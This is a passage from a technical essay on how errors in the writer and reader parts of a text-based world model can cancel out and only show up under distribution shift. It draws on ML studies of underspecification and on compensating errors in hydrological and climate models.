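Codes that replace whole words are easier to work out. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave language models solved examples followed by a new problem, with part of the vocabulary replaced by other words. In one version each replaced word always had the same substitute, so a model could in principle work out the code. In the other the substitute was random each time. With 20 examples, accuracy was higher with the consistent code in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, classified 72.3% of product reviews correctly with the consistent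 code and 64.7% with the random one. With 50 examples the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%.

These gains are modest, and the models got no extra training on the codes, so a reader trained with its writer for thousands of steps could do much better. But Fang and colleagues deliberately picked examples that contained the scrambled words from the new problem. When they picked examples at random, the trends were similar but less stable. A model can't learn what a scrambled word stands for from examples that don't contain it, unless the code follows a wider pattern.

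The extreme case is a reader that has memorised the code word by word. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses such a decoder as a baseline: it stores each coded letter with its solution, and returns a blank for any letter it hasn't seen. Suppose the swapping pair learned "locked" and "unlocked" in this way, and then meets a door that is bolted. What happens depends on whether each component extends the swap to the new word:

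| | Reader takes the new word literally | Reader swaps the new word |
|---|---|---|
| Writer uses the right word | True text, right prediction | True text, wrong prediction |
| Writer swaps the new word | False text, wrong prediction | False text, right prediction |

The prediction fails on a new word only if one component extends the code to that word and the other doesn't. If neither extends it, the text about the bolted door is true and the test reveals no error, although the text about every locked door is still false. If both extend it, the errors still cancel and the prediction is right. A new word is therefore a useful test for a code, but a correct prediction doesn't rule one out.

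Some evidence suggests that hidden channels tend to break on unfamiliar inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) studies image classifiers that first identify readable concepts, such as "stripes", and then use them to choose a label. Some designs also pass information outside the named concepts to the final step, which makes them more accurate on familiar images. On images with added noise, this extra information itself became unfamiliar and did harm, and accuracy stayed well below its usual level even after the experimenters corrected every concept. With corrected concepts, simpler classifiers without the extra channel were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Noise can easily disturb the extra information because it consists of numbers that vary with the whole image. A swap of two English words is probably more robust.

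### Errors that change together

Cancellation can also survive without a complete code, if a shift changes the state error and the reader error by equal and opposite amounts:

$$\Delta s + \Delta r = 0$$

Strict mediation makes cancellation harder to sustain on unfamiliar inputs, because the reader can adjust to a change in the writer's error only if something in the text changes with it.

The text can easily contain such a clue. Suppose that every drawer in the training rooms contains two hidden items, and that the writer mentions the drawers but leaves their contents out of its count. For a room with eleven items, the text is "There are five items and three drawers in the room." The reader has learned to add two for each drawer, so it predicts eleven. With $d$ drawers, the state error is $-2d$ and the reader error is $+2d$. If a tester put ten drawers in each new room, far more than in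 training, every prediction would still be right. The errors stop cancelling only when the number of items per drawer changes. With three items in each drawer, the errors are $-3d$ and $+2d$, so the prediction is too low by one item per drawer.

Shared weights could also link the two errors. Gao and colleagues use one language model for both writing and reading, so a single confusion in that model could produce both. If the model associates "ajar" with shut doors, it may call a shut door "ajar" when it writes and take "ajar" to mean shut when it reads. These errors would cancel in unfamiliar houses as well as familiar ones. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason to expect cancellation to fail more readily with two separately trained components than with one model in both roles.

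### A decomposition in which nothing cancels

Splitting the prediction loss into parts and checking each part might reveal cancelling errors. Tavakoli and Bose provide an exact split for the information bottleneck, a method for compressing an input while keeping what helps to predict some target. Their experiments use images, but the theorem applies to any system of the same form.

Let $X$ be the input, $U$ what the first stage extracts from it, $T$ the compressed version, and $Y$ the thing to predict. A decoder $g$ gives probabilities for $Y$ from $T$ alone. In a text world model we can take $X$ as the history, $U$ as what the writer has worked out, $T$ as the text, $Y$ as the next observation and $g$ as the reader, with the action held fixed. Then

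$$\mathrm{CE}(g) - H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(X;Y \mid U)}_{\text{representation loss}} + \underbrace{I(U;Y \mid T)}_{\text{compression loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(Y \mid T)\,\|\,g(\cdot \mid T))\big]}_{\text{decoder mismatch}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(g)$ is the reader's average loss, which is high when the reader gives low probability to what happens. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the loss that a perfect predictor with the full history would still have. The left side is therefore the avoidable loss.

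Gao and colleagues' version had a single term for the information missing from the text. Here it is divided into representation loss, which is information the writer never had, and compression loss, which is information the writer had but left out. When the number of hidden items varies from room to room, a writer that never notices the drawer causes representation loss, while one that notices the drawer but doesn't mention it causes compression loss.

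None of the three terms can be negative, so they can't offset one another. All three are zero for the counting pair in its training rooms, because "five" always comes from a room with seven items and the reader predicts seven. As in Gao and colleagues' version, the terms don't depend on the ordinary meaning of the text.

To make the cancellation visible, we have to bring in the outside person. Let $m$ be the prediction of someone who takes the text literally. Then

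$$\mathrm{CE}(g) - H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{CE}(m) - H(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{loss from a literal reading}} + \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{CE}(g) - \mathrm{CE}(m)\big]}_{\text{effect of departing from it}}$$

This is just arithmetic, but the second term can be negative. Suppose the text contains "five", the correct count is seven, and the literal reader gives seven a 1% chance in case of a miscount. Its loss is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, per room. The trained reader's loss is zero, so the two terms are +6.6 and −6.6. The errors cancel only relative to the ordinary meaning of the text.

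For the same reason, Tavakoli and Bose's terms don't reveal which component is at fault after a shift. If every new room has nothing hidden, the right answer is five when the text says "five". If every new room has five hidden items, the right answer is seven when the text says "two". The text still determines the right answer in both cases, so all of the loss counts as decoder mismatch. But the text is true in the first set of rooms and five too low in the second, so finding the faulty component requires a separate check of the text against the facts.

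### When one text means two things

Federici and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where different inputs appear but the right answer for each input stays the same, from concept shift, where the right answer for the same input changes. Hiding a different number of items is a covariate shift for the writer, whose history may show the drawer and what is in it. But the writer discards that information, so the reader gets the same text, "five", when the right answer is now different, which is a concept shift.

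Tavakoli and Bose calculate the least this can cost. Let $S$ be the kind of environment, which they call the domain, and let $w_s$ be how often each kind occurs. Let $g_s^*$ be the best possible reader for domain $s$ alone. Any single reader $g$ that serves all the domains then satisfies

$$\sum_s w_s\big[\mathrm{CE}_s(g) - \mathrm{CE}_s(g_s^*)\big] \;\ge\; I(Y;S \mid T)$$

The right side measures how much knowing the domain would help someone who already has the text. The best shared reader, which predicts what usually follows the text when all domains are pooled, reaches this minimum.

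Suppose that half of the rooms have nothing hidden and half have two hidden items, and that the text is "There are five items in the room." The true number is equally likely to be five or seven. A reader that knows which kind of room it is can always be right. The best shared reader has to give each number a probability of one half, so it loses

$$I(Y;S \mid T) = H(Y \mid T) - H(Y \mid T,S) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

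A reader trained only on rooms with two hidden items would do worse. If it gives 99% to seven and 1% to five, its loss is almost zero in familiar rooms but 6.6 bits in the others, for an average of about 3.3 bits. One bit of that average is unavoidable because the text is ambiguous, and the other 2.3 bits come from the reader's confidence.

The loss from not mentioning the difference also depends on how common each kind of room is. In the earlier case, where only 1% of training rooms had nothing hidden, the minimum loss is about 0.08 bits per room. Training therefore gives the writer little reason to mention the difference, although an equal mix at test time would raise the minimum to 1 bit.

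The minimum is zero exactly when the best prediction from each text is the same in every domain. A writer can achieve this by making the text more informative, for example by adding that there is a closed drawer with two items in it. It can also do so by using a consistent code. For the pair that always swaps "locked" and "unlocked", the text "the door is unlocked" means in every game that the door won't open, so a single reader can serve all the games without predicting any worse.

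## Do models that score alike in training come apart when inputs change?

Training that rewards only the prediction gives the same reward to a truthful pair and a pair whose errors cancel. This is an example of underspecification, where many different models fit the training data about equally well and the data don't determine which one training produces. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters by building groups of models with nearly equal scores on held-out data (examples from the training distribution not used in training) and comparing them on unfamiliar inputs.

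### Two errors in an epidemic forecast

Their simplest example is also the closest to cancelling errors. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns. One is $\beta$, the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease. The other is $D$, the number of days a person stays infectious. When $S$ people out of $N$ can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

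$$\beta\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early in an epidemic $S/N$ is close to 1, so the case numbers reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Both values can be wrong without affecting the fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true values are $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$, while the fitted model has $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$:

| Share who can still catch it | True growth rate | Fitted growth rate | Error in first term | Error in second term |
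|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.175 − 0.05 = 0.125 | −0.075 | +0.15 |

The first error shrinks as fewer people can catch the disease, but the second stays the same, so they stop cancelling. At the true peak, 23% of the population is infected at once. The fitted model predicts 58%. The epidemic has reached a stage that the training data didn't cover, even though the disease hasn't changed.

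D'Amour and colleagues simulated this and got forecasts that matched the early data equally well but differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. The forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting. Epidemiologists guard against this partly by measuring each unknown separately, estimating $D$ from data on how the virus behaves in patients and $\beta$ from data on contacts between people. For a textual state, the equivalent is to check the text against the facts.

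### Networks that differ only by chance

Neural networks don't have two labelled unknowns like these, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On versions with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. How well a classifier handled one kind of damage had no clear relation to how well it handled another, so no single shift could have ranked them.

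Another of their examples shows the reason for the spread more clearly. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a formula that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes can use any one of them. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 formulas with different choices of variant. The formulas were about equally accurate for British people, who supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds. A formula's accuracy in the first group barely predicted its accuracy in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean that the formulas ranked in the same order of accuracy in both groups).

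Distribution shift can also expose a fault that every training run shares. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. If the marks contain information that the photograph otherwise lacks, the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use them, and retraining with a new seed won't remove the fault. The counting pair is different because a truthful pair would score just as well in training, so repeated training might produce both kinds.

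McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a similar spread in language. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

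The second test used sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so a model that answers yes whenever the words overlap will get these pairs wrong. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

How much a shift separates the runs depends on which sentences it brings in. Every run scored at least 93% on sentences where word overlap gives the right answer, so those scores can't show which runs rely on overlap. No run scored above 4% on passives, where "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers". The passives expose the fault but barely separate the runs, so a tester who looked only for disagreement between runs would have missed it.

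According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that used sentence structure and the runs that relied on overlap sit in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. More training on the same sentences would therefore probably not turn one kind into the other.

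### Taxi routes with forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to world models. They trained networks to predict the next turn of a taxi ride through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. For all three, the top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time.

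They then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The streets stayed the same, and a valid route to the destination always remained, so a driver with a correct map could have recovered. The table gives the share of rides that were valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
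| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first and third networks perform about the same without detours, but their results differ almost as much as possible at a 10% detour rate. Part of the reason is that detours are less of a shift for the third network, because its training routes were already indirect. In the board game Othello, standard tests also showed little difference between a network trained on artificial games and one trained on championship games. When moves were forced, the first handled them almost perfectly, while the second failed immediately.

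Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained impossible streets, including some that would have needed flyovers. Vafa and colleagues concluded that this network was very far from recovering the true map.

That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in its activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read off the taxi's position at least 90% of the time, and they recovered the right next intersection for 89% of the legal moves they tested. The network also used this information. When they edited its activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, its next move usually suited the new position.

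The detours caused a different problem, in which the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on it. Beckmann and colleagues ran a harsher test that often forced the least likely legal turn, which usually led away from the destination. After many such turns the taxi was still far from its goal, and being that far away so late in a ride is very rare in training. The network's signal for its current position then weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of successful rides rose from 63% to 72%. Many rides still failed for unexplained reasons, but the improvement would be surprising if the network simply had the wrong map.

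The original conclusion may still be right for the two networks trained on shortest routes, where the same methods recovered the correct next intersection for only 24% and 12% of moves.

The detours reliably showed that something was wrong, but a failed ride looks much the same whether the map is wrong or the network has the wrong position on a correct map. Similarly, a wrong prediction from a textual state may come from an error in the text or in the reader.

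### Keeping the inputs and changing the task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the question instead of the inputs. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as

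$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that had based its orbits on this law should have picked up the new task easily.

The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

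Testing on more solar systems of the same kind would not have revealed this, since the network already handled new ones well. The experiment shows that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task. It is weaker evidence about what the network contained beforehand, because the extra training changed the network. The taxi case is a reason to be careful, as the map turned out to be present even though the behaviour suggested otherwise.

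An Othello result in the same work is closer to a false state with correct predictions. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted legal moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. In those cases the wrong squares, like the fried cookbook in Gao and colleagues' example, don't affect what comes next, so no other error has to cancel them.

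Such errors should show up over longer sequences of moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states of a game like this, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long. In a version of Connect Four invented for the 2024 work, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. The number of discs in each column matters only near the end of the game.

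### Text world models in new conditions

Text-based world models have performed well under some shifts. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the next observation in several text environments. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, more than 99% of the predictions matched the real observation exactly. When the researchers changed the layout of the rooms and introduced new types of room, agents acting inside the world model still succeeded about as often as they did in the real game.

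Changing the agent caused more trouble. The training data came from games played by GPT-4o, and weaker agents make moves that GPT-4o rarely makes. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues let an agent choose its actions inside the world model, replayed those actions in the real game, and divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's normal success rate. In ScienceWorld, this ratio was 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. It rose to 0.81 when they replaced three quarters of the training games with games from three other agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini.

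The size of that improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded. The replayed actions solved 6% of tasks before the change and 10% after it. The average ratio for all four agents missing from the training data rose only from 0.83 to 0.91. Still, it makes sense that a new room would be easier for the model than a strange sequence of actions. If the model has learned what happens when someone opens a drawer, it can apply that in any kitchen, but an agent that keeps trying pointless actions takes it into situations with few training examples. A tester who varied only the rooms would have overestimated the model.

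These models also had help in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where they received a full description of the starting state, including things the player couldn't see. A writer usually has to infer such facts from the history.

More importantly, they produce no textual state. One model goes straight from the history to the next observation, and the other neural networks in these experiments are also undivided. Their failures show that a score on ordinary inputs can hide a fault, but this doesn't require a second fault that cancels the first. BERT's word-overlap rule, for example, gives the right answer on many ordinary sentences by itself. Only the epidemic model has two named parts with opposite errors, and those parts are numbers rather than text. Gao and colleagues' nine-step rollouts involve a writer and a reader, but they weren't a test for cancelling errors. A direct test would train many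 writer–reader pairs to the same score, check each text against the facts, and see whether the pairs with false texts fail more often after a shift.

### When the shifted score follows the ordinary one

There is also strong evidence that models with similar ordinary accuracy often have similar accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a line. Ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted data, but the size of the drop was predictable from a model's ordinary accuracy.

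If that were true of every shift, two equally accurate pairs would lose the same amount of accuracy when the inputs changed, and a tester would learn almost nothing about which pair had a false text.

This conflicts with D'Amour and colleagues less than it seems to. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, so the ordinary score explains most of the differences between them. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with equal ordinary scores, and how much those models differed depended on the shift. The standard deviation was only 0.2 points on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, smaller than on pixelated photographs.

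Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. In one data set, models have to sort microscope images of tissue by whether they show a tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, so the shift changed features that some models had probably learned to rely on. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

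*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the relation can reverse. Noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make the models with better ordinary scores do worse after a shift.

A straight-line relation between average scores can also hide a failure in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many of these straight lines come from combining different kinds of shifted examples. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university news article, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from another setting that the best models got wrong. The team separated out examples that were simply hard to classify. Among the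 rest were large groups with something recognisable in common, where the usual relation between scores in the two settings did not hold. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, reports that the largest group made up 75% of a shifted data set and that the strongest negative correlation was −0.92.

A large group of similar examples that the best models get wrong is evidence that the models share a systematic flaw. Finding only some examples they get wrong is weaker evidence, because a search through enough examples will always find some.

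The counting pair's errors would be easy to miss in the same way. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 rooms from a new game, and 950 of them happen to have exactly two hidden items. The pair is right in those 950 rooms and wrong in all of the other 50, so it scores 95%, and the tester could mistake it for a slightly imperfect model that works well on new rooms.

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data from its outputs alone, which would help testers find such groups without knowing the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they fail when the data divide into groups along a strong misleading correlation. When the researchers instead divided a data set by type of object, four of the five methods they tried ranked models fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.92, while the fifth did much worse, at 0.28 to 0.51. The estimates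 are therefore least reliable for the kind of fault that a learned correction would cause, so a tester still needs the true number of items in each new room.

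## What have hydrology and climate science learned from testing models in new conditions?

River and climate models have separate parts, such as those for evaporation and cloud cover, unlike most of the neural networks in these experiments. For decades, the people who build these models have looked for errors in one part that compensate for errors in another.

### Many settings that fit one river

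A rainfall–runoff model predicts a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains into it. The simpler models treat the catchment as a few leaking tanks. Nobody can measure how fast these imaginary tanks leak, so hydrologists calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters, such as the leak rates, until the predicted flow matches the recorded flow.

Calibration can compensate for a measurement error. In a hypothetical catchment, 1,000 mm of rain falls in a wet year, 700 mm evaporates and 300 mm reaches the river. The rain gauge misses a tenth of the rain and records 900 mm. If calibration adjusts evaporation to match the river flow, it sets evaporation to 600 mm, because 900 − 600 = 300. The modelled flow is correct, but the rainfall and evaporation are both 100 mm too low. If a worse gauge recorded 800 mm, the model would fit just as well with evaporation set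 to 500 mm.

Hydrologists use the term equifinality when many different models fit the observations acceptably and the data can't easily rule any of them out (Beven, 2005, *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*). The term comes from the study of landforms, where similar hills can have quite different histories. Beven explains that hydrologists add processes to a model to compare ideas about how a catchment works, and each process brings new parameters, often without new measurements to estimate them. Errors in the rain record, the equations and the flow measurements may all contribute to a wrong prediction, but at any moment the only number available to diagnose them is the gap between predicted and measured flow.

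Some hydrologists search for the single best set of parameters. Beven prefers to keep all the acceptable sets and treat the spread of their predictions as uncertainty, because the apparent best set may change with the calibration data.

### Calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests, with harder tests for models intended for harder tasks. In a split-sample test, a hydrologist calibrates the model on one part of the record and tests it on another. In a differential split-sample test, the two parts have different climates, so a model calibrated on wet years has to predict dry ones, or the reverse. Klemeš regarded passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

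In the invented catchment, suppose that a dry year has 800 mm of rain and evaporation stays at 700 mm:

| | True rain | Recorded rain | True flow | Predicted flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet year (calibration) | 1,000 mm | 900 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm |
| Dry year (test) | 800 mm | 720 mm | 100 mm | 120 mm |

The gauge now misses only 80 mm, but the calibrated evaporation still makes up for 100 mm, so the predicted flow is 20 mm too high. Calibrating on the dry year instead would have set evaporation at 620 mm and made the predicted flow for the wet year 20 mm too low.

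Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, found errors in these directions in real rivers. They applied three models, with four to seven parameters each, to 216 catchments in southeast Australia. They calibrated each model on every ten-year period with enough data and tested it on every other such period that didn't overlap, rather than choosing a wet and a dry period in advance. This gave up to 156 tests per catchment.

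Some decades are harder to predict than others, whatever the parameters. To allow for this, they compared each transferred model with the same model calibrated on the test decade itself. If $\varepsilon_{D \to R}$ is the error on decade $R$ with parameters from decade $D$, the loss from the transfer is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{D \to R}}{\varepsilon_{R \to R}} - 1$$

A similar comparison would be useful for a writer and reader, with a pair trained on the new inputs as the baseline, since those inputs may simply be harder.

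The table gives the typical loss:

| Model | Both decades about equally wet | Calibration decade 15% wetter |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 20% | 30% |

Much of the loss therefore occurs even without a change in average rainfall. Models tended to predict too much flow when calibrated on wetter decades and too little when calibrated on drier ones. Temperature changes had no comparable effect on the overall loss, probably because water is what limits flow in this region.

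Results differed widely between catchments around these averages. On the Rose River, predictions for one decade were much the same whichever decade the model was calibrated on. On Pranjip Creek, they varied widely and correlated almost perfectly with how wet the calibration decade had been. Coron and colleagues couldn't explain the differences, although the worst cases were in catchments where little of the rain reaches the river. In the invented example, an error of 20 mm is small compared with the rain but is a fifth of the dry year's flow, which suggests a reason for this pattern.

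Cancelling errors would explain the direction of these failures, but there are other possible explanations. Coron and colleagues suspect that the models account for water incorrectly, partly because calibration offsets errors in the rainfall data. They also mention groundwater moving between catchments, and catchments that behave differently in wet and dry periods. MORDOR6 has an explicit learned correction, a parameter that rescales the rainfall, and its performance fell the most when rainfall changed. With only three models, this may well be a coincidence.

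GR4J had done much better in France. *Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian et al., 2009) reports median scores across 600 catchments there of 0.80 in the ordinary split-sample test and 0.79 in the differential one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. Rainfall in southeast Australia is unusually variable, so the French test may have been a milder shift. The median fell to 0.55 when the model used parameters from neighbouring catchments, so it was much more sensitive to a change of place than to a change of climate. A test on wet and dry years alone would have missed this.

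Behfar, Booij and Nourani compared two tank models with two machine-learning models. Both kinds captured how the river responds to rain, but the tank models did better in the differential test, possibly because their structure rules out some of the ways a more flexible model can fit the record.

### Climate models that agree about the past

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found a similar compensation in climate models between forcing and climate sensitivity. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two between models and was lower in the more sensitive models. Much of the difference came from aerosols, fine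 particles that mostly cool the planet, whose assumed effect varied threefold.

A simple formula shows why such models can agree about the past and disagree about the future. While forcing keeps rising, warming is roughly the net forcing divided by the model's resistance to warming, which tends to be low in sensitive models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a resistance of 1.25 and strong aerosol cooling of 1.5, while model B has a resistance of 2.5 and weak aerosol cooling of 0.5. Greenhouse forcing is 2.5 today and 7.5 later, and the aerosols don't change:

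$$\text{Today:}\quad A = \frac{2.5-1.5}{1.25} = 0.8\,^\circ\mathrm{C}, \qquad B = \frac{2.5-0.5}{2.5} = 0.8\,^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

$$\text{Later:}\quad A = \frac{7.5-1.5}{1.25} = 4.8\,^\circ\mathrm{C}, \qquad B = \frac{7.5-0.5}{2.5} = 2.8\,^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The models' predictions differ only when the ratio of greenhouse gas forcing to aerosol forcing changes. If aerosol cooling also tripled, both would predict 2.4 °C, despite the large change in forcing.

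Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, give figures for 23 newer models, which include a real pair of this kind:

| | MIROC-ESM | GFDL-ESM2M |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 4.7 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Net forcing around 2003 | 1.1 W/m² | 2.0 W/m² |
| Warming by 2003 | 0.7 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming by 2003 from greenhouse gases alone | 1.3 °C | 1.0 °C |
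| Warming by 2095 with high emissions | 5.5 °C | 3.5 °C |

The fourth row comes from simulations of the past that include greenhouse gases but leave out other influences. Removing the aerosols is enough to show that MIROC-ESM is the more responsive model, even without the 2095 projections. The gap in 2095 is only partly due to sensitivity, because MIROC-ESM also has somewhat more forcing by then.

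### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Across all their models, Forster and colleagues found only a weak version of Kiehl's pattern. Sensitivity explained 19% of the variation in forcing, compared with 50% in Kiehl's models and 24% in the generation of models between the two. Several of the newer models had a large forcing and warmed too much. But among the models that matched the observed warming trend, sensitivity explained 74% of the variation.

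Forster and colleagues saw no sign that modelling groups had adjusted their aerosols to fit the record. Selection is enough to produce the stronger pattern. If warming is forcing divided by resistance, models with the same warming must have forcing in proportion to resistance, even if nobody tuned them. Selection could have the same effect on textual states. A developer who trained a hundred writer-reader pairs and kept the ones with the best predictions would be selecting for cancelling errors as well as small ones, even if no reader had learned to correct its writer.

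In the next generation of climate models, the compensation is largely due to clouds. Models whose clouds amplify warming more also tend to have clouds that cool the planet more in response to aerosols. These effects offset each other in the global average, but human-made aerosols are concentrated in the northern hemisphere, so the difference in warming between the hemispheres can distinguish models with similar global averages. The observed difference fits the less sensitive models better. Testing a more detailed prediction can therefore expose cancelling errors without new inputs.

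Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, argues that this kind of compensation is neither surprising nor a problem in itself. Modellers know how much the planet has warmed, and this influences their choices, intentionally or not. The match with past warming is therefore a constraint that helped shape the models, not an independent test of them. In Knutti's simulations with a simpler model, a correlation as strong as the one in the real models narrowed the range of projected warming by only about 20%.

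This is a good defence of using many models to estimate a range, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on the internal workings of one model, as a person reading a textual state does.

More worryingly, Knutti reports that only 7 of the 23 models in that generation included the main way aerosols cool the planet by altering clouds, yet as a group the models matched the observed warming well. In the simpler model, an extra 0.5 watts per square metre of aerosol cooling spoiled the match, and restoring it by raising sensitivity alone required an increase of at least 2 °C. Either the missing effect is small, as Knutti thinks most likely, or something else in the models made up for its absence.

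### Forecasts too short for other parts to react

A climate model's long-run averages combine errors from many interacting processes. Even a good formula for clouds will give bad clouds if the rest of the model supplies the wrong temperature and humidity. Phillips, Potter and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Parameterizations in General Circulation Models*, dealt with this by borrowing a method from weather forecasting:

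1. Set the model's atmosphere to the observed weather on a particular day.
2. Run the model for about five days.
3. Compare the result with the weather that followed, and with separate measurements of clouds, radiation and rain.
4. Repeat from many starting days and look for errors that persist in the average.

In the first days of a simulation, the model's winds, temperatures and humidity are still close to the truth. A persistent error at this stage comes mostly from the formulas for processes too small for the model's grid, such as clouds, because the rest of the model hasn't had time to drift and offset it.

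Phillips and colleagues made 30 such forecasts for June 1997 with a model called CAM2. In its long runs, CAM2 put too much rain in a second band south of the main tropical rain belt in the Pacific. This band was already developing within the five-day forecasts. CAM2's air was also too cold near the boundary between the tropical lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, but this error built up gradually, and the method is poorly suited to slow errors. A one-step test of a text world model would similarly miss an error that accumulates over many updates.

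The method also depends on a trustworthy starting point. Earlier attempts failed because the "observed" weather came partly from a forecasting model, which fills in the gaps between measurements, and that model's errors influenced it too much. The same could happen if a language model wrote the supposedly true text used to test a reader, so facts from a game engine would be safer.

### What carries over to textual states

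Changing one driver at a time should be easier in a text game than in a river. In the Australian records, hotter decades were usually drier too, so Coron and colleagues had to separate the effects of heat and rainfall afterwards. A game designer can change the number of hidden items without changing anything else. The Australian results are also a reason not to settle on one driver too early, since a test that varied only temperature would have missed most of the problem.

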